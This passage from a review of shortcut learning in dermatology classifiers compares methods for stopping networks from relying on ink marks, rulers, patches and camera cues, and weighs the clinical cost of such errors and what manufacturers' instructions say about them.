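For the 2020 experiment, the researchers used Learning Not to Learn with seven artifact heads at once, one for each artifact they had labelled by hand. They trained the extractor and the diagnosis head for 100 passes through the data, then added the artifact heads and trained for another 100. The table gives AUCs on the trap test and on the dermoscopic images and clinical photographs (ordinary close-ups) in the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, which has both for nearly every lesion. "Average background" marks networks that received each lesion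 on the average training image, as in the hidden-lesion experiment.

| Network | Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18 | Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| ResNet-18 | Unlearning | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inception-v4 | Ordinary | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | Average background | 0.558 | 0.724 | – |
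| ResNet-152 | Unlearning | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

The ordinary ResNet-18 ranked the trap images slightly worse than chance, as a network would if artifacts misled it. Unlearning raised its AUC only to about 0.5. The same network scored 0.760 on the Atlas, so it had learned something useful about lesions, but artifacts were probably still offsetting much of that on the trap test. Hiding the background gave a higher trap-test AUC of 0.624 but slightly lowered the Atlas score.

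The researchers stressed the gains on clinical photographs, where the larger ResNet-152 reached 0.701. But they gave no score for ResNet-152 without unlearning, so the gain over Inception-v4 could come from the change of network. Unlearning added 0.024 on clinical photographs and 0.038 on dermoscopic ones for ResNet-18, the only network with a direct comparison.

They also tried using ten times as many training images with automatic artifact labels, making the artifact heads deeper, and attaching them at a different point in ResNet-152. None of these changes improved the results. They concluded that such methods were not ready to solve the problem.

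### One artifact at a time

*Skin Deep Unlearning*, by Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, disputed that conclusion, arguing that nobody had tested the seven heads separately, so one or two could have worsened the whole network's performance or interfered with the others. It also noted that the 2020 study tried only one unlearning method.

Researchers trained separate networks to unlearn ink and rulers, using 35,574 ISIC images from 2017 and 2020. They labelled the ink with a colour search, which found most of it, and corrected the labels by eye. The search failed for rulers, whose pixels resemble hair, so they labelled those by checking every image.

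They skewed the training data for ink as they did for rulers, by removing the benign images with ink and adding 20 altered copies of each malignant image with ink. They then tested the networks on the Heidelberg lesions with and without each artifact. The AUCs are averages over six training runs.

| Training | Ink test: unmarked | Ink test: marked | Ruler test: plain | Ruler test: with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
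| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Confusion loss and reversal together | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

All three methods reduced the AUC lost to the artifacts, and none noticeably harmed performance on the plain photographs. The best result for each artifact recovered about 60% of the loss from ink and 75% of the loss from rulers. When rulers were present, the ordinary network ranked about 416 of the 2,461 melanoma–nevus pairs in the wrong order. The best unlearning method reduced this to about 103, compared with two or three on the plain photographs. The networks therefore still used both artifacts, though much less.

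Learning Not to Learn did best on ink and worst on rulers, which a developer couldn't have known in advance. Choosing the best method for each artifact after seeing the test results makes unlearning look slightly better than it would on new images. The researchers tested each network only with the artifact it had unlearned, so the experiment can't show whether the network that unlearned ink came to rely more on rulers.

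### Unlearning the camera

The same method can work on cues that nobody can point to in the picture, as long as there is a label for them. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained networks to unlearn the instrument, with image size as its label, and this time didn't skew the data. These are the AUCs for Turning a Blind Eye on two network designs:

| Test images | ResNeXt-101, ordinary | ResNeXt-101, unlearning | ResNet-101, ordinary | ResNet-101, unlearning |
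|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.802 | 0.746 |
| Atlas, clinical | 0.616 | 0.674 | 0.606 | 0.541 |
| Hospital in Seoul, clinical | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.704 | 0.617 |
| 100 ISIC images shown to dermatologists, dermoscopic | 0.853 | 0.908 | 0.877 | 0.809 |
| 100 other images shown to dermatologists, clinical | 0.744 | 0.768 | 0.819 | 0.808 |

Unlearning helped ResNeXt-101 on four of the five test sets and hurt ResNet-101 on all five. Across all five model designs and three unlearning methods, it raised the AUC in 44 of 75 comparisons. Turning a Blind Eye raised it in 18 of 25, and Learning Not to Learn in only 10 of 25. Gains were most common on the Seoul photographs (13 of 15) and least common on the dermoscopic Atlas images (4 of 15), even though the Atlas images are closer to the training images.

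Unlearning the instrument alone also worked better overall than unlearning it together with ink or rulers. This gives some support to the criticism of the seven-head design. But Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei didn't run the 2020 trap test, so their results don't show that separate heads would have passed it.

### What the features still reveal

The features may still encode the artifact even when the artifact head scores poorly, because the extractor may have learned to hide it only from that particular head. A stricter check is to train a new classifier on the finished features. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, ran this check on chest X-rays and retinal scans. In their X-ray training set, the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of images. A new classifier could predict the patient's sex from the features with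 85% accuracy after ordinary training and 69% after unlearning with a reversed gradient, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations of label and cue until they are as common as the others. It often did as well as unlearning or better. When the researchers reversed the link between sex and diagnosis in the test images, the AUC was 0.46 after ordinary training, 0.64 after unlearning and 0.84 after rebalancing. On the retinal scans, unlearning did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.90 for rebalancing.

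Rebalancing skin images requires the same artifact labels as unlearning, so it is an obvious method to compare with unlearning. It also requires examples of each combination of artifact and diagnosis. It could work for ink, which appears on both melanomas and nevi in the ISIC archive, but not for coloured patches, because there are no malignant images with patches to repeat.

### Penalising explanations

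Rieger and colleagues tried to stop a network from using those patches by adding a penalty to its training. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits a network's output into β, the part that comes from a chosen region, and γ, everything else. Training then minimises

diagnosis error + λ × |β(patch)|

so the network pays a price whenever a patch contributes to its answer. If λ is too small, the price is not worth avoiding.

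The method needs the position of each patch. A program found the patches by dividing each picture into areas of similar colour and marking those whose colour differed strongly from typical white skin. This saves labelling the patches by hand, but the rule would need changing for darker skin, which it could mistake for a patch.

The researchers compared a VGG16 network trained this way with three others. RRR ("right for the right reasons") is an older penalty on how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the patch's pixels. The AUCs are averages over three runs.

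| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| RRR penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP improved the AUC by 0.02 on images without patches, so it didn't make the network worse at classifying lesions. The AUC was only 0.01 higher than when the network was trained without the patch images. Heat maps also showed that the network put less weight on the patches.

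None of this tests the dangerous case, a patch beside a cancer, because the researchers made no such images. Nauta and colleagues later inserted patches into images and showed that a classifier can score well on an ordinary test set and still misclassify such cases.

The poor result for RRR may be weak evidence against the method, because memory limits forced the researchers to train it in small batches and kept them from tuning it fully. A modified RRR gave the most consistent results of four correction methods in Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues' *Reveal to Revise* (2023).

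### Finding the artifact inside the network

Pahde and colleagues wanted to reduce the work of labelling. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Group the network's heat maps by similarity, or collect the photographs that most strongly activate each internal feature, and look for groups that share an artifact.
2. Find the artifact's concept vector, its direction in the network's activations, and use it to outline the artifact in each picture.
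3. Use these outlines or directions to correct the network.
4. Paste the artifact into test images and measure the remaining effect.

A person still has to recognise that a group of images shows an artifact, but doesn't have to look through the whole collection. On ISIC 2019, the procedure found band-aids, rulers and skin markings. The researchers also created their own shortcut by writing text on some training images of one diagnosis.

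One study corrected three network designs by retraining only their last layers. It reports results for RRR and an alternative, a-ClArC, which adds the artifact's direction to the activations of all images during retraining so that the artifact no longer distinguishes one diagnosis from another.

| Network and artifact | Correction | Share of heat map on the artifact | Accuracy with artifact pasted in | Accuracy on original images |
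|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, band-aid | None | 45.5% | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| VGG-16, band-aid | RRR | 14.3% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| VGG-16, text | None | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16, text | RRR | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, text | None | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, text | a-ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

Heat maps are a poor way to judge these repairs because they can favor the wrong one. RRR moved most of VGG-16's heat map off the text, but the text still severely reduced the network's accuracy. With a-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy recovered from 30.2% to 79.4%, even though its heat map stayed on the text.

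The researchers also used RRR to correct VGG-16 for three artifacts in turn, keeping each earlier penalty in place. After each round, they pasted in each of the three artifacts separately, which directly tests whether correcting for one artifact shifts the model's reliance to another.

| Corrected so far | Accuracy with skin marking | With band-aid | With ruler | Original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
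| Nothing | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 80.1% |
| Skin marking | 72.2% | 72.6% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Skin marking and band-aid | 72.3% | 74.6% | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| All three | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

Correcting for one artifact didn't make the other two noticeably more harmful, so there is no sign that the network shifted its reliance from one to another. The corrections also had only small effects. After all of them, the network still lost eight points when a ruler was pasted in, though some of that loss could come from the ruler covering part of the lesion.

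Penalties of this kind need a specific image region to act on, and Pahde and colleagues noted in 2025 that slight shifts in colour or brightness between devices have no such region. They added that a network's features for lesion colours may be entangled with those for natural skin tone, in which case suppressing one would also damage the other.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which hides failures on rare combinations. Suppose a training set has 90 melanomas with a ruler, on which the network's error is 0.1, and 10 without, on which it is 1.5. The average is only 0.24. A method called GroupDRO instead minimises the error of whichever group is currently worst:

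error = max over groups e of (average error in group e)

In this example, it would concentrate on the ten melanomas without a ruler, where the ruler shortcut fails.

Bissoto and colleagues (2022) grouped their training images by diagnosis and by which of seven automatically labelled artifacts were present. Just over 90 of the 256 possible groups contained any images. The team trained ResNet-50 networks on 12,360 images and tested them on the hardest trap set.

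They combined this with NoiseCrop, which changes only the test photographs. It replaces the skin around the lesion with random coloured noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the picture, which also removes any information about its size.

| Method | AUC on the hardest trap set |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.58 |
| GroupDRO | 0.68 |
| Ordinary training, NoiseCrop at test time | about 0.72 |
| GroupDRO, NoiseCrop at test time | 0.74 |

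The third row is the most surprising. The ordinary network had learned a good deal about lesions despite the heavily biased training images, but visible artifacts had more influence on its predictions. Hiding the artifacts was enough to make the network use what it had learned about lesions, without any retraining.

To find out whether the repaired networks had learned to use the lesion or only to ignore the seven labelled artifacts, the researchers tested them on four outside datasets. GroupDRO helped consistently on PH2, whose dark corners resemble those in the training images. It gave no gain on the dermoscopic Atlas images, which have few dark corners and a different style of ruler. The full method, with NoiseCrop, helped consistently only on PAD-UFES-20, which consists of smartphone photographs that contain ink marks, and did worse on the other three.

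Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to avoid the artifacts they were trained on. They thought it less likely that NoiseCrop did poorly because the noise confused the networks, since it had caused no trouble on ISIC images. The more worrying explanation is that the skin around the lesion contained other, unlabelled cues that had been helping all the networks. Their experiments can't show which explanation is right, but NoiseCrop's results are the most direct evidence that networks may still use other artifacts after the labelled ones are removed.

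*EPVT* (2023) uses a similar idea in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. It learns a separate prompt for each group of training images. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on four outside collections of skin images and six biased sets of ISIC images.

### Marking points on each new photograph

Another repair leaves the trained network unchanged and selects among its features separately for each photograph. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, had a person mark some points on the lesion and an equal number on the background or on artifacts. The last layer of the network produces many feature maps, or channels, each showing where in the picture a feature responds. For channel c, the method calculates

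S_c = αP_c − (1 − α)N_c

where P_c is the channel's total response at the lesion points, N_c is its total at the other points, and α sets the balance between them. It keeps the 10% of channels with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero.

With α at 0.4, a channel that totals 5 on the lesion and 1 on a ruler scores 1.4. A channel that totals 4 on the lesion and 6 on the ruler scores −2.0, so the method probably discards it, even though it also responds to the lesion.

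On the hardest trap set, the AUC of an ordinary network rose from 0.584 to 0.750 with 20 points marked on the lesion and 20 on artifacts. NoiseCrop, which needs a full outline of the lesion, reached 0.727. With just one point on the lesion and one anywhere on the background, the AUC was 0.682. It was 0.722 when the second point was on an artifact and α was lowered to 0.2.

The method gives the doctor a small extra task at every diagnosis. It also works only if the person recognises the artifact, or at least if the misleading cue lies outside the lesion. The researchers placed points on dark corners, rulers, ink and patches, but not on hair or gel, which are hard to mark with a few points. They tested the method only on ISIC 2019 trap sets, so they didn't find out whether it also helps with images from another clinic.

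### Changing the skin around the lesion

*CAMEO* edits training images to make the background vary too much to predict the diagnosis. It uses heat maps from an existing classifier to outline each lesion, then repaints only the area outside the outline with synthetic skin of a different tone. The network trains on both the original and the repainted images. Melanomas and other lesions all have at least one repainted copy, so that repainting isn't linked to either class.

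The outlines need no manual labels, but they are rough. Their average overlap with dermatologists' outlines was 0.42 on the Jaccard index. Noise too faint to notice substantially changed the heat maps for 24.8% of the images. Those images get extra copies repainted in a wider range of skin tones.

To test whether the network still used the background, the researchers placed 150 lesions on six skin tones. The prediction changed in 19.8% of cases for the ordinary network and 5.4% for CAMEO. On 342 test images with swapped backgrounds, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for the ordinary network and 2.1 for CAMEO, averaged over five training runs. On the unedited images, the main CAMEO model classified 286 correctly and the ordinary one 290, a difference well within chance.

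These tests favour CAMEO, because they used the same kind of edit as its training images did. Comparisons with other types of training on the swapped set help to show what was responsible:

| Training | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic skin tones (CAMEO) | 0.836 | 0.810 |
| Random unrealistic backgrounds | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| One flat colour (an earlier version) | 0.787 | 0.564 |
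| Gradient reversal on the brightness of the picture's border | 0.833 | 0.734 |

Random backgrounds worked as well as realistic ones, so variety seems to matter more than exact skin tones. The flat fill gave the network a new cue, so its reliance again shifted from the artifact to a trace of the edit. Gradient reversal did no better than ordinary training, which averaged 0.745 over five runs. The gradient reversal result comes from a single run with one label, so it is weak evidence against unlearning in general.

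The researchers also tested the networks on 100 real photographs of darker skin from the ISIC archive. CAMEO classified 66 correctly and the ordinary network 64, while a network trained on all the available images, without class balancing or repainting, classified 82 correctly. On the 63 images that most resembled the training data, CAMEO's AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.796 for the ordinary network. These figures are imprecise because the sample is small, but they give no sign that a steadier response to synthetic backgrounds carried over to real patients with darker skin. CAMEO's handling of rulers was also limited to erasing them from the heat maps. The researchers did not insert rulers or ink into the test images to check whether the retrained network still responded to them.

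## Whether a doctor's mark is legitimate evidence, and what errors cost

A doctor's ink mark may be legitimate evidence of melanoma, although every repair described so far assumes that a classifier should ignore it. A doctor who draws around a mole has examined it, perhaps felt it, and heard from the patient whether it has changed. The ink may be the only trace of this information in the photograph. If doctors mark lesions they find suspicious more often than others, and their suspicions are better than chance, a classifier that ignores ink discards useful evidence.

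The second premise is sound. The German dermatologists in Brinker and colleagues' test flagged 74% of melanomas and 40% of nevi. If ink marked exactly the lesions they flagged, its presence would raise a 2% chance of melanoma to 3.6%.

The premise that a doctor's ink mark points to melanoma has little support. The Heidelberg group found ink about equally rare on melanomas and nevi in the ISIC archive. In *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, Swedish dermatologists kept inked photographs in their data because they doubted that colleagues mark invasive melanomas more often than other pigmented lesions chosen for removal. If they are right, ink shows only that a lesion is due for removal. Neither source rules out a stronger link at a particular clinic.

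Even if ink is evidence, the Heidelberg device gave it too much weight. Its scores for some nevi seem to have jumped from near 0 to near 1. If the scores are read as probabilities, a rise from 0.05 to 0.95 multiplies the odds of melanoma by 361, which would be right only if ink were 361 times as common on melanomas as on nevi that look the same. But the manufacturer, FotoFinder (2024), describes the score in its manual for Moleanalyzer-Pro 6.1 as an assessment of similarity to malignant lesions, not as a probability. By that definition ink shouldn't affect the score, because drawing beside a mole doesn't make the mole look more like a melanoma.

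### A second opinion that repeats the first

FotoFinder intends the software for dermatologists who want more information before deciding on a biopsy. These doctors already know whether they find the lesion suspicious. Suppose a doctor who performs like the German dermatologists examines 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas, and inks the suspicious ones, catching 15 melanomas and missing 5. A classifier that followed the ink would flag the same 15 and miss the same 5, and the doctor could mistake its agreement for confirmation.

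A classifier that was no better than the doctor but made its mistakes independently would catch about four of the five melanomas the doctor missed. It would also add about 235 false alarms to the doctor's 392. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some melanomas are hard for both to detect. But a classifier can only find a melanoma the doctor overlooked if it bases its prediction on the lesion rather than on the doctor's mark.

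A subtler error occurs when a classifier uses both the lesion and the ink, and the doctor then counts the same suspicion again. Suppose the doctor's suspicion doubles the odds of melanoma and the look of the lesion multiplies them by five. Starting from a 2% chance, the two together give 17%. If the classifier's estimate already includes the suspicion and the doctor adds it again, the estimate rises to 29%.

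A mark can add little once a doctor has chosen the lesions, as the Australian study by Miller and colleagues shows. All 373 lesions had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, so ink recording that suspicion would have appeared on every photograph and could not have separated the 114 melanomas from the rest. The device separated them slightly. Of the lesions it flagged, 37.5% were melanomas, compared with 23.2% of those it didn't flag.

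### Where the cue would hold

Ink can mean different things, or be absent, depending on who takes the photograph and why.

| Photograph | What ink would record | Use of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at a clinic that inks only suspicious lesions | The doctor's suspicion | Holds while the clinic keeps its habits |
| Same clinic, doctor wants a second opinion | A suspicion the doctor already has | Correct, but adds nothing |
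| Lesions awaiting surgery | That a surgeon will remove the lesion | Fails to separate them, since all have ink |
| Follow-up of many moles | Which mole to photograph again | Fails, with false alarms |
| Patient's own phone picture | Nothing, as no doctor has marked it | Fails, with missed melanomas |

The follow-up case is realistic because, as *Skin Deep Unlearning* notes, some dermatologists use marks to show where a lesion is.

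The phone picture is a problem because a classifier that scores inked lesions higher will tend to score unmarked ones lower. If 60% of melanomas and 20% of nevi in the training images have ink, its absence halves the odds of melanoma. A melanoma that deserves a score of 0.60 would get 0.43 and fall below the usual threshold. Patients already use such software without a doctor. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use (For Patients)* (2026) describes the company's program DERM as suitable for self-checks with a smartphone camera.

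A clinic that wants a program to consider the doctor's opinion could record it in a form alongside the photograph. The entry would then mean the same thing everywhere, the program could handle a missing entry properly, and a doctor who wanted the program's independent opinion could leave the entry blank.

### What errors cost among 1,000 lesions

The error rates in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, the Heidelberg ink study, give a rough idea of the consequences for a hypothetical clinic that photographs 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas. By contrast, Nauta and colleagues found that coloured patches lower scores.

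| Classifier and images | False alarms | Melanomas missed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg device, no ink | 156 | 1 | 84% |
| Heidelberg device, ink on every lesion | 531 | 0 | 47% |
| Nauta's classifier, no patches | 208 | 2 | 79% |
| Nauta's classifier, patch beside every lesion | 1 | 16 | 98% |

Ink adds about 375 false alarms and lowers the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas from about one in 9 to one in 28. Each false alarm means worry and another examination for the patient, and perhaps a scar from an unnecessary biopsy.

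The patches, by contrast, nearly eliminate false alarms and raise accuracy from 79% to 98%, but the classifier misses 14 more melanomas. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the patches help.

Which errors matter more depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma. In this example, ink helps the device catch at most one more melanoma, with about 430 added false alarms for each extra melanoma caught. Patches prevent only about 15 false alarms for each extra melanoma missed. Both cues are therefore harmful if one missed melanoma is as bad as between 15 and 430 false alarms. The 430 figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single melanoma that the device caught only when ink was present.

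The Heidelberg rates come from one small test set, scored in 2018 with an older version of the software. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a current version. Counting only the uncertainty in specificity, the 95% confidence intervals run from 100 to 235 false alarms without ink and from 439 to 620 with it. The patch rates come from a different classifier and from malignant lesions of several kinds, so the two halves of the table can't be used to compare the products.

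The Heidelberg nevi were also fairly easy to classify. At the Australian error rates, however much ink contributed to them, the device would raise about 454 false alarms among the 1,000 lesions and miss 7 melanomas. These figures are probably too pessimistic for a clinic where only 2% of lesions are melanomas, because the Australian doctors had already excluded the obviously harmless lesions.

The example also assumes ink on every lesion. If a clinic inked only 2.3% of its nevi, as in the ISIC archive, it would get about nine extra false alarms per 1,000 lesions. The harm would be large only in clinics that routinely mark lesions before photographing them.

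### Manufacturers' instructions

Winkler and colleagues advised doctors to keep ink out of images meant for a classifier, and later gave the same advice about scale bars. FotoFinder's 2024 manual includes part of this advice, warning doctors not to use the AI score on hairy areas or within 30 mm of "contaminations or markings (e.g. tattoos)". The lenses behind the ISIC images are at most 30 mm across, so with a centred lesion this rules out almost any mark that a dermoscopic photograph could show. FotoFinder's *skeen* (2025), a manual for a mobile device that sends its images to the same classifier, repeats the rule.

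The hair rule is harder to follow because FotoFinder doesn't define a hairy area, so each doctor has to decide. If any visible hair counted, the rule would exclude more than half of the ISIC 2019 images that Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labelled.

FotoFinder's list of foreseeable misuse includes breaking these rules by requesting a score despite body hair, a visible tattoo or a lesion of the wrong size. The company suggests using the heat map to notice interfering factors, but the heat map works only with the online version of the score, and such maps can mislead.

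The list of exclusions doesn't include scale bars, although four of the six that Winkler and colleagues tested sharply reduced the device's specificity. FotoFinder sells a lens whose glass tube puts a millimetre scale in the picture, and explains how to calibrate the software with it. The company advises treating the AI score "with reservations" when the user has calibrated an image manually. It is unknown whether this scale resembles any of the harmful bars.

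Instructions for other products mostly concern things on the lesion:

- SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026), for a phone app aimed at the general public, advises against photographing spots that contain foreign matter such as marker, tattoo ink or skin cream, or that have a lot of hair over them.
- NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments and devices, lists exclusions for DERM in the scope of an assessment. They include lesions that hair, tattoos or scars obscure, and lesions that a doctor has already biopsied. Ink or a ruler on the skin beside the lesion is not on the list.
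- Skin Analytics' *DERM Instructions for Use* (2026), written for clinicians, covers both dermoscopic and ordinary photographs of adults. A ruler is more likely in the ordinary ones, because the guidance for photographers recommends it.

Automatic checks catch some poor photographs. SkinVision's app takes a picture only when it detects the spot and the image is in focus and clear, and Skinive's app prompts the user for a new photograph if the quality is too low. But a photograph of a mole circled in purple ink could pass a check for sharpness and lighting. A program could run an ink detector first and score only unmarked images. The detector would need testing at each clinic, because Bissoto and colleagues' ink detector did much worse on Atlas images than on ISIC images.

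As a further safeguard, a panel of dermatologists assesses pictures in which SkinVision finds signs of skin cancer. The panel could correct a false alarm caused by ink. But if an artifact lowered a melanoma's score enough for the app to miss it, the panel would not review the picture, and a user who reported no symptoms would get advice to check the spot again within three months.

### Guidance that asks for a ruler

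Advice to photographers often conflicts with advice to users of classifiers because photographers are advised on the assumption that a person will look at the picture. NHS Lothian's *Image Capture Guidance*, from the health board for the Edinburgh area, suggests placing a ruler next to the skin concern so that the dermatologist can judge its size. The RCGP, the professional body for British family doctors, also recommends a measuring scale in close-up photographs. Both recommendations are sensible for a human reader, but if a service later sent the same photographs to a classifier, the rulers would be part of the classifier's input.

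NHS Lothian advises avoiding flash where possible, while the RCGP recommends it for ordinary photographs. DeGrave and colleagues found that colour shifts alone could change classifiers' scores, so a classifier might score the same mole differently depending on which advice the photographer followed.

Regulatory guidance that names surgical ink or rulers as a source of error in dermatology classifiers is hard to find. NICE comes closest with its list for DERM, but it is an advisory body rather than a regulator.

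Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei think it is unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits. They also object to cropping, because an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid losing important parts of the image, which takes time and money. Taking two photographs would avoid most of these problems. The doctor would photograph the bare lesion for the classifier, then add the ruler or ink and photograph it again for colleagues. Doctors would only have to change the order of their work. This doesn't help with existing photographs, or with services that receive a single picture from someone else.

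The Swedish dermatologists take a different view and want developers to train and test networks on imperfect images like those in real clinics. That makes sense for testing, but a network trained on such images learns to ignore ink only if ink is about equally common for every diagnosis.

### Marks in a field evaluation

Field evaluations could show how often artifacts cause errors in practice, but in the recent Australian one, Miller and colleagues don't report whether any of their 373 photographs contained ink, a scale bar or hair. They neither excluded such images nor analysed them separately. The only limit they mention is that lesions over 40 mm didn't fit the camera, although FotoFinder's later manual sets a maximum of 20 mm for the AI score.

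Ink was probably rare, because the doctors photographed each lesion before the biopsy. It is less clear how common scale bars were. Neither is likely to be the main reason for the poor results, because in Heidelberg ink and scale bars mainly increased false alarms, whereas in Australia the device also missed more than a third of the melanomas.

Analysing the photographs with artifacts separately would have been difficult anyway. If artifacts were as common as in ISIC 2019, about 9 of the 373 photographs would contain ink and about 50 a ruler. Nine images are too few to measure an effect, so an evaluation would need thousands of lesions or, more cheaply, a second photograph of each lesion with the mark added. The Australian researchers asked for the scores only after each consultation, so that the device could not influence the doctors. As a result, their study also doesn't show whether a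 doctor would discount a high score for an inked mole.
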